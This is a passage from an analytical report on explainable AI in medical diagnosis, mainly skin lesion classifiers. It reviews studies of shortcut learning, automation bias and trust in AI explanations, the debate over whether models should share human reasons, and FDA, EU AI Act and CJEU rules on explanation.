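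In 2021, Edward Korot and colleagues provided evidence against the possibility that the network had found some quirk of the cameras or the clinics. They used another network trained for the same task, which was right for 86.5 per cent of the photographs in its internal test and 78.6 per cent of those from a separate eye hospital. At that hospital, it was right for 85.4 per cent of healthy eyes but only 69.4 per cent of eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp central vision. It was almost as accurate on healthy eyes there as in its internal test overall, and less accurate when disease had altered the fovea, which is what we'd expect if it responded to real anatomy in or near the fovea.

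A network that can tell men's retinas from women's helps a researcher who wants to know whether they differ. But the ability to recognise sex can still be a shortcut in another task, and DeGrave and colleagues worried about it in networks that diagnose COVID-19. If such a network detects only the patient's sex, its output gives a doctor very little information about whether the patient's lungs are infected.

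In one chess study, people learned from the model. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its internal activity for concepts that helped explain its choice of moves. They kept concepts that another program could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human play. Four leading grandmasters tried positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions, on which all four did better.

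Four players are a small sample, and the study counted AlphaZero's own choices as the right answers, so it shows that people could learn the concepts more than it shows that the concepts are sound. AlphaZero's wins are better evidence of soundness. The rules determine who has won and are the same in every game, so AlphaZero can't benefit from a quirk in the data, as a medical model can when ink happens to accompany melanoma in an image archive. Medical models seldom have such a reliable test. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar strategies of recent networks may be very valuable for biomedical images, but a hospital can't assume that an unfamiliar strategy is sound because it is accurate on the hospital's own data.

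An overlap score can't distinguish a discovery from a shortcut, because both rely on features that people didn't use as evidence. The difference is whether the feature still predicts the answer when circumstances change, which usually depends on why the two are connected. Suppose a melanoma classifier relies on the apparently normal skin just beyond the lesion's edge. It might be detecting cancerous cells there, which would be a discovery, or faint traces of ink, which would be a shortcut.

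The hospital could first test the classifier on photographs from clinics that never mark the skin. If its accuracy fell, ink would be the more likely explanation. Engineers could also replace the surrounding skin in the photographs and check whether the score changes. Pathologists could examine tissue from that area to see whether cancerous cells are more common where the classifier gives a high score. Finally, dermatologists could learn to look for the same sign and use biopsies of new patients to check whether it improves their diagnoses.

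The tissue samples are the most important of these checks because they could show why a sign is linked to the diagnosis. A shortcut such as the patient's sex can pass an external test when the new hospital has the same imbalance as the old one, and a dermatologist could learn to use it too. Until someone finds the cause of the link, a sign that has worked in several hospitals may still fail in another.

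## How agreement affects people's trust

A dermatologist who finds her own reasons in a classifier's explanation may well trust its diagnosis more. Whether that added trust is justified depends on how often the classifier is right when it gives those reasons. Trust is *warranted* when the system is reliable enough to justify it. Doctors can trust a system too little and override good advice, or trust it too much and accept bad advice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when the advice is wrong.

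### Following right advice and following wrong advice

To tell whether people's trust in a system is warranted, researchers need cases with known answers, and they need to count separately how often people follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong. People's ratings of their own trust on a scale don't show whether that trust is warranted.

Let *p* be the share of cases the system gets right, *r* the share of its right advice that a doctor follows, and *w* the share of its wrong advice that she follows. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, so her accuracy is

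*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

Suppose a hospital adds explanations to a skin classifier, and its doctors start to follow the advice more often.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Doctors' accuracy if the classifier is right 80% of the time | Doctors' accuracy if it is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 85% | 50% | 78% | 71% |
| Verdict and explanation | 95% | 90% | 78% | 61% |

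With the better classifier, the explanation raises the share of advice the doctors follow from 78 to 94 per cent. Their accuracy doesn't change, because for every 100 lesions they gain eight right answers and lose eight, though the result would probably look like a success on a questionnaire. With the worse classifier, they lose ten more right answers per 100 lesions than they gain. The explanation has made the doctors less able to tell good advice from bad, since the gap between *r* and *w* has shrunk from 35 percentage points to 5.

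A doctor who gives the same answer as the system might have reached it alone, so it is better to record her answer both before and after she sees the system's advice. Researchers can also ask how confident she is and check whether she is right more often when she is more confident.

### Shared reasons and dermatologists' trust

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether shared reasons raise trust. Their system looked for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or white lines, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features. It had learned these features from 3,611 magnified images that 14 dermatologists had annotated.

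The researchers then asked 116 clinicians to diagnose melanomas and ordinary moles in three phases. In the first phase, the clinicians worked alone, chose the features that supported their diagnosis and marked them on the image. In the second, they saw the system's diagnosis. In the third, they also saw the system's confidence and the features it gave to support its diagnosis, which were described in words and outlined on the image. They rated their trust in each of the system's decisions from 1 to 10.

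Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap in reasons with the *Dice coefficient*, which is twice the number of shared features divided by the total number that the two sides chose. If a clinician chooses two features and the system chooses three, with one in common, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.40. The average overlap between the system and a clinician was 0.27, about the same as between two clinicians (0.28).

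When the clinician and the system agreed on the diagnosis, trust rose only slightly with the overlap between their explanations (rank correlation 0.087). The correlation was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for moles. The system's most common explanation for a mole was "melanoma simulator" (a mole that resembles a melanoma). One annotator had used this label for most moles, and many participants disagreed with it, which may be why more overlap did not bring more trust for moles.

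The clinicians' trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the diagnosis. Their trust ratings averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they didn't. The correlation with overlap might have another cause, since a textbook melanoma could produce both shared features and high trust. Chanda and colleagues checked this with the ratings from the second phase, before anyone had seen an explanation, and found no significant correlation. But they pooled melanomas and moles, so the check doesn't rule out this other cause for melanomas alone.

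The reported average increase in trust from explanations was 17.52 per cent, but the average ratings rose only from about 6.7 to 7.0, or about 4 per cent. The larger figure is probably an average of the percentage changes for single images. Such an average exaggerates increases, because a change from 2 to 4 counts as +100 per cent but a change from 4 to 2 counts as only −50 per cent.

Clinicians' balanced accuracy rose from 66.2 per cent without the system to 72.3 per cent with its diagnoses. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2 per cent, which was not a significant improvement. Clinicians agreed with 63 per cent of the system's wrong diagnoses before they saw explanations and 67.9 per cent afterwards. This increase wasn't significant either, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 11. If the system was right on 81 per cent of the images, as it was on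 its test set, agreement with its correct diagnoses rose by only about 2 points. The study is therefore good evidence that explanations raise trust a little, but it provides no evidence that they helped clinicians judge when to trust the system.

A follow-up had a more positive result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists, who each diagnosed 16 images. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9 per cent with the system's diagnoses alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations as well. The improvement was statistically significant but amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. The researchers suggest that explanations may have helped this time because the classifier was more accurate, participants didn't have to rate anything, and they saw only the explanation the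 system was most confident in.

The dermatologists also saw every image first without the explanation and then with it, so a second look may account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember few of the medical images they see. Even so, a group that looked twice without explanations would have been a better comparison.

The eye movements are some evidence of when people check a system's advice. Before they saw explanations, dermatologists fixed their gaze on an average of 14.2 points when they agreed with the system and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Disagreement may have prompted them to look more closely, although difficult lesions could also have caused both the disagreement and the longer inspection. If disagreement does prompt closer inspection, doctors are less likely to look closely when they agree with the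 system, including when both have made the same mistake.

### Lay people and primary care physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared how lay people and physicians respond to explanations. The preprint came out in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

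In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, all of which saw the AI's prediction and confidence. One group saw nothing else, and each of the other three also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. Half of the participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice, and the other half saw the advice first.

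Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent with the AI's help. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of advice.

| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, describes the published version in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. That account gives the same results for written explanations, rounded to 13 and 21 per cent.

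Because there were only two possible answers, a fall of 21.1 points in accuracy means that people agreed with wrong advice 21.1 points more often. The written explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong advice, so it didn't make people better at spotting errors. It still had the best overall result because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. The overall differences between the four kinds of advice weren't statistically significant. But when the AI was wrong, written explanations reduced accuracy more than the prediction alone did, and that difference was statistically significant.

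The table also allows a rough estimate of when written explanations stop being worthwhile. Compared with the prediction alone, they add 4.8 points when the AI is right and subtract 6.5 points when it is wrong. If these effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, explanations would stop helping overall once it was right less than about 58 per cent of the time. A classifier that relies on ink could easily fall that low in a new clinic, while its explanations remained just as convincing. The estimate treats all mistakes alike, although missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole.

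These written explanations are plausible without being faithful, since a separate model, GPT-4V, wrote them from the classifier's output. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is one of the criteria dermatologists use, and Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included made-up signs. More often, they cited ambiguous criteria that the lesion only partly met. A lay reader who looked for asymmetry could probably find some and might take it as confirmation.

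Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people gained more from poor written explanations than from poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images, which suggests that they didn't judge the content very well. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article on the published version, reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. They were also more confident in their wrong answers when a language model helped them.

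The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, which was to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images of various skin conditions. The AI was right on about 9.5 of the 12 on average. The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time without the AI and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it.

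The resilience that Xu and colleagues report in physicians may come partly from how difficult the task was. Accuracy can't fall far from 11.5 per cent, and a physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis scores the same as before. A better test would count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that experience protects against bad advice.

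They also counted "deferential" participants, defined as those who were never right when the AI was wrong. This measure mixes deference with lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5 per cent chance of being right on each image would, about three times in four, be wrong on all two or three images that the AI got wrong, and so would count as deferential. The finding that deferential people did worse without the AI is therefore partly a result of the definition.

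The preprint and the accounts of the published version emphasise different findings about physicians. In discussing the effects of language model explanations, the preprint's abstract describes experienced physicians as benefiting whether or not the AI was right. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, and that language model explanations raised their accuracy least. The preprint's detailed results have the same order, with a gain of 25.8 points for the prediction alone and 17.7 for written explanations, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that explanations brought physicians no clear gain in accuracy than that they did harm.

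Written explanations may still have helped the physicians judge when they were likely to be right. In the preprint, the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without the AI. This could matter in practice even if their first answers were no better, because a physician who knows when she is likely to be wrong can ask a specialist.

### Seeing the advice first

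The participants who saw the AI's advice before answering could then answer again with the advice hidden. Among both lay people and physicians, their final accuracy was about the same as that of participants who answered first and saw the advice afterwards.

Presenting the advice first may have made more difference to how people used it. Among lay people, this raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 points, although the increase wasn't statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. If the researchers divided the 153 physicians evenly among the eight conditions, each had about 19 people, so the increase amounts to three or four physicians. Columbia DBMI quotes the lead author, Orson Xu, as saying that written explanations presented first produced particularly strong deference in physicians, but the preprint's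 numbers are too small to establish this firmly.

There is still a good reason to let a doctor answer before she sees the AI's explanation. If she first reads "melanoma, because of the irregular border", she may look for irregularity in the lesion. If she has already written "mole", she has to decide whether the AI's reasons justify changing her mind. Recording her first answer also lets the hospital see when the advice changed a decision and whether it improved it.

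### Formats for radiologists

Explanations were more useful to specialists working in their own field. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 cases each. Every case included a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

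| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points |

The step-by-step format was also significantly better than each of the others. Length alone can't explain this, because the lists of five were slightly longer, averaging 209 words against 189. But GPT-4's main diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 13 with the list, so some of the benefit may come from better diagnoses rather than better explanations.

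Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors. An article in the trade press, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, reports that this format led to more appropriate reliance, while a list of five possible diagnoses increased the risk of following incorrect suggestions. This is surprising because physicians routinely compare possible diagnoses this way, which is supposed to keep them from settling on one too early. The familiar format may have made the advice look more careful than it was. The first suggestion on the list was also wrong more often, which gave physicians more incorrect advice to follow.

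The radiologists' results don't contradict those of the primary care physicians. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, compared with six for the primary care physicians, and were doing their usual kind of work, while the primary care physicians were working outside their speciality. The radiologists also had a written description of each case, so they could check a step such as "the liver contains several masses" against the facts. The primary care physicians had only a photograph.

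### How the display changes perceived agreement

People can see more or less agreement in a saliency map even when its measured overlap with a lesion stays the same. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps of everyday objects in one of three styles. The styles were a mask that showed only the areas above a threshold, contour lines like those on a walking map, and a coloured heat map. For each image, participants saw nine versions with different display settings and chose all those that captured the object well.

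People accepted more versions when the saliency map's actual overlap with the object was greater. For every 0.1 increase in IoU, which measures this overlap, people accepted about 0.8 more heat maps or contour drawings, but only about 0.4 more masks. Contours and heat maps let people discount weakly highlighted areas, while a mask shows everything above the threshold as equally important. For example, one participant accepted six heat maps of a polar bear, while another accepted only three masks made from the same saliency map.

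People also accepted more versions of a map when it spread beyond the object (an average of 3.6 out of nine) than when it covered only part of the object (2.4). The settings mattered too, and a designer can make a map that spreads too far look well aligned by raising the threshold.

With a skin classifier, the preference for generous maps could lead people to miss a shortcut. Many people might accept a map that covers the lesion and the ink beside it, but reject one that covers only a small but important part of the border. Zhao and colleagues studied lay people and everyday objects, and asked about agreement, not trust, so we don't know how strongly dermatologists would share this preference. The dermatologists who advised Chanda and colleagues on the 2024 system said that heat maps obscured the lesion, and the system used white outlines instead.

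### When a familiar reason is worth trusting

A familiar reason is easier to check because the reader knows what to look for. It is also easier to accept without checking because it sounds like something a competent person would say. A familiar reason justifies trust only if the system gives it more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

For example, suppose 80 per cent of a classifier's "malignant" verdicts are right, and it cites an irregular border in 90 per cent of those. If it also cites one in 90 per cent of its wrong verdicts, a dermatologist learns nothing from the explanation, and the chance that the verdict is right remains 80 per cent. If it cites one in only 30 per cent of its wrong verdicts, a verdict with that explanation is right 92 per cent of the time (0.72/0.78), and a verdict without it only 36 per cent (0.08/0.22). She should then trust a verdict more when it comes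 with this familiar reason, and be suspicious when the reason is missing.

A language model used to justify whatever a classifier predicts is likely to produce uninformative explanations, because it can describe something irregular about most lesion borders. Chanda and colleagues' system derives its diagnosis from the features it reports, so its explanations are more likely to differ when the diagnosis is wrong. But the system can also get the features wrong, so someone needs to measure how often that happens.

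Readers can do some of this sorting themselves if they can tell when a cited feature isn't there. This is easiest for experts in the task who have already reached their own answer and are reading a specific claim about something they can see. For example, "the border is notched at the lower left" is easier to disprove than "the lesion has concerning features". Unchecked acceptance is most likely when a lay person reads a fluent explanation before forming a view, or when the advice confirms what the reader already thought. Time pressure probably makes it more likely, although none of these experiments tested that.

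Even a careful check can't show that the classifier used the reason it gave. A melanoma can have the ragged border that the classifier cites even if the classifier based its diagnosis on ink in the image.

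## Whether a model should have to share human reasons

A hospital could decide to buy only classifiers that rely on the same evidence as its dermatologists. This rule would exclude the ink classifier, but it might also exclude one that finds more melanomas than any dermatologist by using a sign nobody has noticed. People usually defend such rules by saying that they make failures predictable, let people contest errors, show who is responsible and keep a delegate faithful to the person it acts for. Most of these benefits only require people to know the model's reasons, but keeping a delegate faithful may require it to have the same reasons as the person.

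### What people would gain

A doctor who knows that a classifier relies on ragged borders can predict that it will do badly on blurred photographs, and if she knew that it relied on ink, she could predict its failures on unmarked lesions just as well. The advantage of a familiar sign is that she already knows many of its exceptions, such as a harmless mole that looks ragged because someone has scratched it. Somebody would still have to discover the exceptions to an unfamiliar sign.

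To contest an error, people need reasons they can understand, but not necessarily reasons they would use themselves. If a bank's system refuses a loan because it has the wrong address on file, the applicant can correct the address even if no loan officer would have considered where she lived. She would have much more trouble disputing a refusal based on a pattern that no one can describe.

Responsibility is less clear-cut. If a dermatologist removes a harmless mole because she accepted a classifier's assessment of its border, it is fair to hold her responsible for that judgement, since she could have checked the border. If the classifier relied on something she can't see, she is responsible only for deciding to trust it, and whoever tested and approved the system would be responsible for the rest. Medicine already divides responsibility this way for blood tests, where the doctor isn't responsible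 for the chemistry.

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make the argument about delegates in *Position*. They imagine a physician whose hospital requires her to let an AI system decide which dying patient gets a kidney. One system decides as she would when calm and rested. Another makes similar decisions by a method she understands but finds foreign. The researchers expect many people to prefer the first system, which they call *cognitively aligned* because it reasons as its user would with enough time and information, and reports that reasoning faithfully. They claim that some people, organisations and governments may trust only such systems to act for them when the stakes are high, but not that such systems are always best.

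A biopsy can show whether a skin lesion was malignant, so a hospital can count a classifier's mistakes without knowing its reasons. The kidney case is different because no test shows who should have received the kidney. If two systems agree on every past case and disagree on the next one, the physician can only judge between them by their reasons.

Even a delegate needn't match its principal exactly. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which military medics were willing to let colleagues with a different tolerance for personal risk decide which casualties to treat first, as long as that tolerance fell within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who would favour his own group. A requirement to share human reasons would therefore have to specify which reasons are unacceptable and which differences in the weight given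 to reasons don't matter.

A requirement that a model share human reasons would also have to specify whether those are the reasons people act on or the ones they endorse. Keswani and colleagues describe a hiring manager who says she values varied educational backgrounds but whose choices strongly favour elite universities. They think a system should reflect the reasoning she endorses, and suggest showing her the conflict so that she can decide whether to change the model or her own decisions.

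### A survey of what people want

To find out whether people want AI that thinks like them, Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific. The participants read about three kinds of AI:

- *Process-hidden AI* can't accurately say how it reached its output.
- *Machine-reasoning AI* explains itself accurately, but its reasoning can feel foreign and is very different from the participant's own.
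- *Human-reasoning AI* explains itself accurately, and its reasoning mirrors how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem.

Survey participants were told to assume that all three kinds of AI were equally accurate. 86.6 per cent said they could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer human-reasoning AI, although this is a weak test of preference. They then chose between the three kinds in 16 domains, with "no preference" as a fourth option. A statistically significant majority chose human-reasoning AI in five domains, including moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. Participants were least likely to have a preference about weather forecasts and scheduling meetings. This roughly fits the difference between kidneys and skin lesions, because people can soon check a forecast against the weather but have no comparable way to check an answer to a moral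 dilemma.

Participants also answered more detailed questions about kidney allocation and self-driving cars. Most considered accuracy essential. Over a quarter considered it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter considered this very desirable. When they ranked versions of the systems, they put human-reasoning AI that was easy to understand but impossible to modify above machine-reasoning AI that was easy to understand and modify.

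A hospital can't learn from the survey how much accuracy people would give up for shared reasons, because the question ruled out any difference in accuracy. The descriptions also favoured human reasoning, because they used "thoughtful" and "informed" for it and "foreign" for machine reasoning. Describing machine reasoning as thorough and consistent might have produced different results. The description of human-reasoning AI also doesn't state that it reasons like the participant, so a preference for it is only indirect evidence that people want AI to think as they do.

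Keswani and colleagues call the survey a proof of concept and want others to repeat it with more varied populations and different kinds of expertise. They also cite Chanda and colleagues' study of dermatologists, but it found only a very weak link between shared reasons and trust. There is better evidence that people would like systems to share their reasons than that people rely on systems more wisely when they do.

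### Treatments that nobody can explain

Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work, because trials and experience show that they help. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Some ethicists argue that doctors should treat an opaque classifier the same way and ask for proof of its accuracy before asking for its reasons.

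A plausible explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. A trial of high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer ended early because more of them were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. If specialists' theories are often mistaken, a classifier that relies on the same theories may make the same mistakes.

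Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ground this view in the theory of knowledge. They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is reliable, even when nobody can follow its calculations. Testing, checks under varied conditions and its record in use can all provide evidence that it is reliable. But Durán and Jongsma don't think a justified belief settles what the doctor should do. She may be justified in believing that a lesion is malignant and still have to consider whether surgery is right for a frail patient.

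The comparison with drugs is imperfect because aspirin acts on the body in much the same way in every hospital, while the cues a classifier relies on can disappear when a clinic changes its camera or stops marking lesions. A high score on a hospital's archive is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful drug trial. A closer equivalent would be a trial in working clinics that compares patients' outcomes with and without the classifier. Defenders of opaque models often ask for such trials, and would restrict each system to the tasks on which it has passed.

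Both sides use an example from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who studied models that predict whether a patient will die of pneumonia. The models predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. Using such a model to decide who could safely go home would have endangered these patients. Supporters of transparency say this shows why someone has to be able to read the model.

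Their opponents reply that the prediction was correct, since patients with asthma did die less often under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. They have a point, but a hospital has to notice this mistake before making it, and a doctor who sees "asthma lowers the risk" is likely to object at once. A trial would also reveal the problem, but possibly after some patients had died.

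### Explanations after the fact and models people can read

A further objection is that today's explanations don't give doctors the insight they want. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current methods aren't reliable enough to support decisions about individual patients. When a heat map highlights part of an X-ray, a doctor tends to assume that the model used whatever feature she would have looked at there. Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations can help developers examine a model's general behaviour, but that thorough testing protects patients better. The failures of saliency maps to reveal unknown shortcuts support their argument.

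Cynthia Rudin accepts much of this criticism but draws a different conclusion. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that any explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong about it, because an explanation that was always right would be the model itself. She concludes that developers should build models that people can read directly when the decisions are important. One of her example models uses three rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score whose formula is secret.

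Rudin's example also shows that a readable model's reasons may not match anyone's. One of its rules applies only to men. Many judges would refuse to treat a defendant's sex as a reason to detain him, so they could reject the model even though they can see exactly what it does.

A readable model can also combine acceptable considerations in an unfamiliar way. Keswani and colleagues point out that developers often model people's moral choices as a weighted sum, while many people who describe their decisions in interviews use rules with thresholds. Suppose a physician considers only patients who would gain at least five years of life from a kidney and gives it to the one who has waited longest, while a model adds each patient's years waited to the years gained.

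| | Years waited | Years gained | Model's total | Physician's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 9 | 3 | 12 | Not eligible |
| Patient B | 3 | 8 | 11 | Gets the kidney |

The model would give the kidney to patient A. Anyone can check its addition, and it uses the same two facts as the physician, but its decision isn't based on her reasons.

The accuracy lost by making a model readable seems to depend on the task. Keswani and colleagues follow Rudin in arguing that, in principle, a readable model need not be less accurate at all. Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck models graded knee X-rays as well as an ordinary network did, but the one De Santis and colleagues built for skin lesions was about four or five percentage points less accurate. Rudin's case is also easier to make for a table of facts about a defendant than for a photograph, where someone first has to turn pixels into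 features that a person can name.

### What three points of accuracy are worth

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two classifiers for skin lesions. One relies on a pattern in the skin around the lesion that no dermatologist recognises, and it correctly classifies 91 per cent of the photographs in the hospital's archive. The other relies on border and colour, as dermatologists do, and correctly classifies 88 per cent. If these figures hold in the clinic, the first classifier will make 30 fewer mistakes per 1,000 lesions.

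The hospital should first check that the difference is real. If engineers tested each classifier on a separate set of 300 photographs, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points, so the familiar classifier could easily be as good. They would measure the difference more precisely by testing both on the same, larger set.

Total accuracy also hides what kind of mistakes the classifiers make. If 100 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, the results might look like this:

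| | Missed melanomas | False alarms | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar classifier | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Familiar classifier | 10 | 110 | 120 |

The more accurate classifier misses twice as many melanomas, which most hospitals would consider worse than 40 extra false alarms. This problem is unrelated to whether a classifier shares human reasons, and engineers might be able to correct it by lowering the score at which the unfamiliar classifier reports a melanoma. The hospital should compare the two classifiers after such adjustments.

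The harder part is to estimate what happens when conditions change. Let *s* be the share of the clinic's photographs taken under conditions that differ from the archive's. On those photographs, let the unfamiliar classifier lose *u* percentage points of accuracy and the familiar one *f*. The unfamiliar classifier is still more accurate overall as long as

*s* × (*u* − *f*) < 3

If the unfamiliar classifier loses 35 points and the familiar one loses 5, the two are equally accurate when *s* is 3/30, or 10 per cent. A clinic where a fifth of the photographs come from a new camera would therefore do better with the familiar classifier. But if cancerous cells cause the pattern in the surrounding skin, the unfamiliar classifier may lose no more than the familiar one, and would then be the better choice however much the conditions change.

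To settle this argument, the hospital needs to know how its future photographs will differ from the archive and how much accuracy each classifier will lose as a result. Tests at other clinics can provide estimates, but only for the kinds of change found there. Knowing why the pattern predicts melanoma would help the hospital estimate the effects of other changes. The classifier that relies on dermatologists' evidence needs the same tests, because that evidence can also fail.

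It also matters how soon anyone would notice a failure. Doctors seldom biopsy a lesion they believe is benign, so a missed melanoma may go undetected for months. If the classifier uses familiar features, a dermatologist might notice sooner that it is labelling smooth moles as ragged-bordered, but she has no similar way to check a pattern she can't recognise.

This checking could more than make up for the three-point difference in accuracy. Suppose she follows 95 per cent of the right advice from either classifier, but 90 per cent of the wrong advice from the unfamiliar one and only 60 per cent from the familiar one. Her own accuracy would then be about 87 per cent with the unfamiliar classifier and 88 per cent with the familiar one. But the experiments on trust give little assurance that she would catch that many more errors, so the hospital would have to measure this with its own doctors.

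A strict rule that a model must share human reasons is hard to defend for diagnosing skin lesions. If the unfamiliar classifier has kept its advantage in trials under the conditions where the hospital will use it, refusing it means more wrong diagnoses. Without such trials, a three-point advantage on archived cases is a poor reason to choose it. The case for shared reasons is stronger in kidney allocation, where this comparison isn't possible because a system's "accuracy" is only its agreement with somebody's judgement.

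### What the law asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a law passed in 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that the software is intended to let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The latest version of the FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), sets out how developers can meet this condition.

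The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how developers built and tested the algorithm and what data they used, so that a doctor can judge whether the data represent her patients. The software should also show when information about the individual patient is missing or unexpected. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the doctor is unlikely to have time for a review.

The FDA guidance doesn't require software to reason as a doctor does, and it accepts machine learning as a method, but it favours familiar evidence. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules on software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if the software meets the other conditions. It would enforce them if the software also used genetic variants whose relevance to the recommendation isn't established.

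A skin lesion classifier can't use the exemption, however good its explanations are, because software that analyses medical images remains a device, and the FDA counts dermatology images as medical images. The condition about independent review is therefore a test of which software can avoid device regulation, not a general rule for medical AI.

The European Union's AI Act sets broader duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Their providers must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. People overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stay alert to automation bias. A classifier that relies on evidence no dermatologist uses could still meet these duties, as long as the dermatologist could interpret the result and knew when not to trust it.

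These duties don't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of products with their own safety rules. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so a high-risk lesion classifier would normally have until August 2028.

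European data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a mobile phone company that had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good.

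The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand them. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet couldn't refuse just because its method was complex. If it believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh both sides' interests.

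In this report's terms, the CJEU requires explanations to be faithful and intelligible, but it doesn't require human reasons. "You would have got the contract if you had lived in another district" could satisfy the ruling even if no human credit officer would have thought the district relevant. The woman could then argue that her address is a bad reason to refuse her a phone contract.

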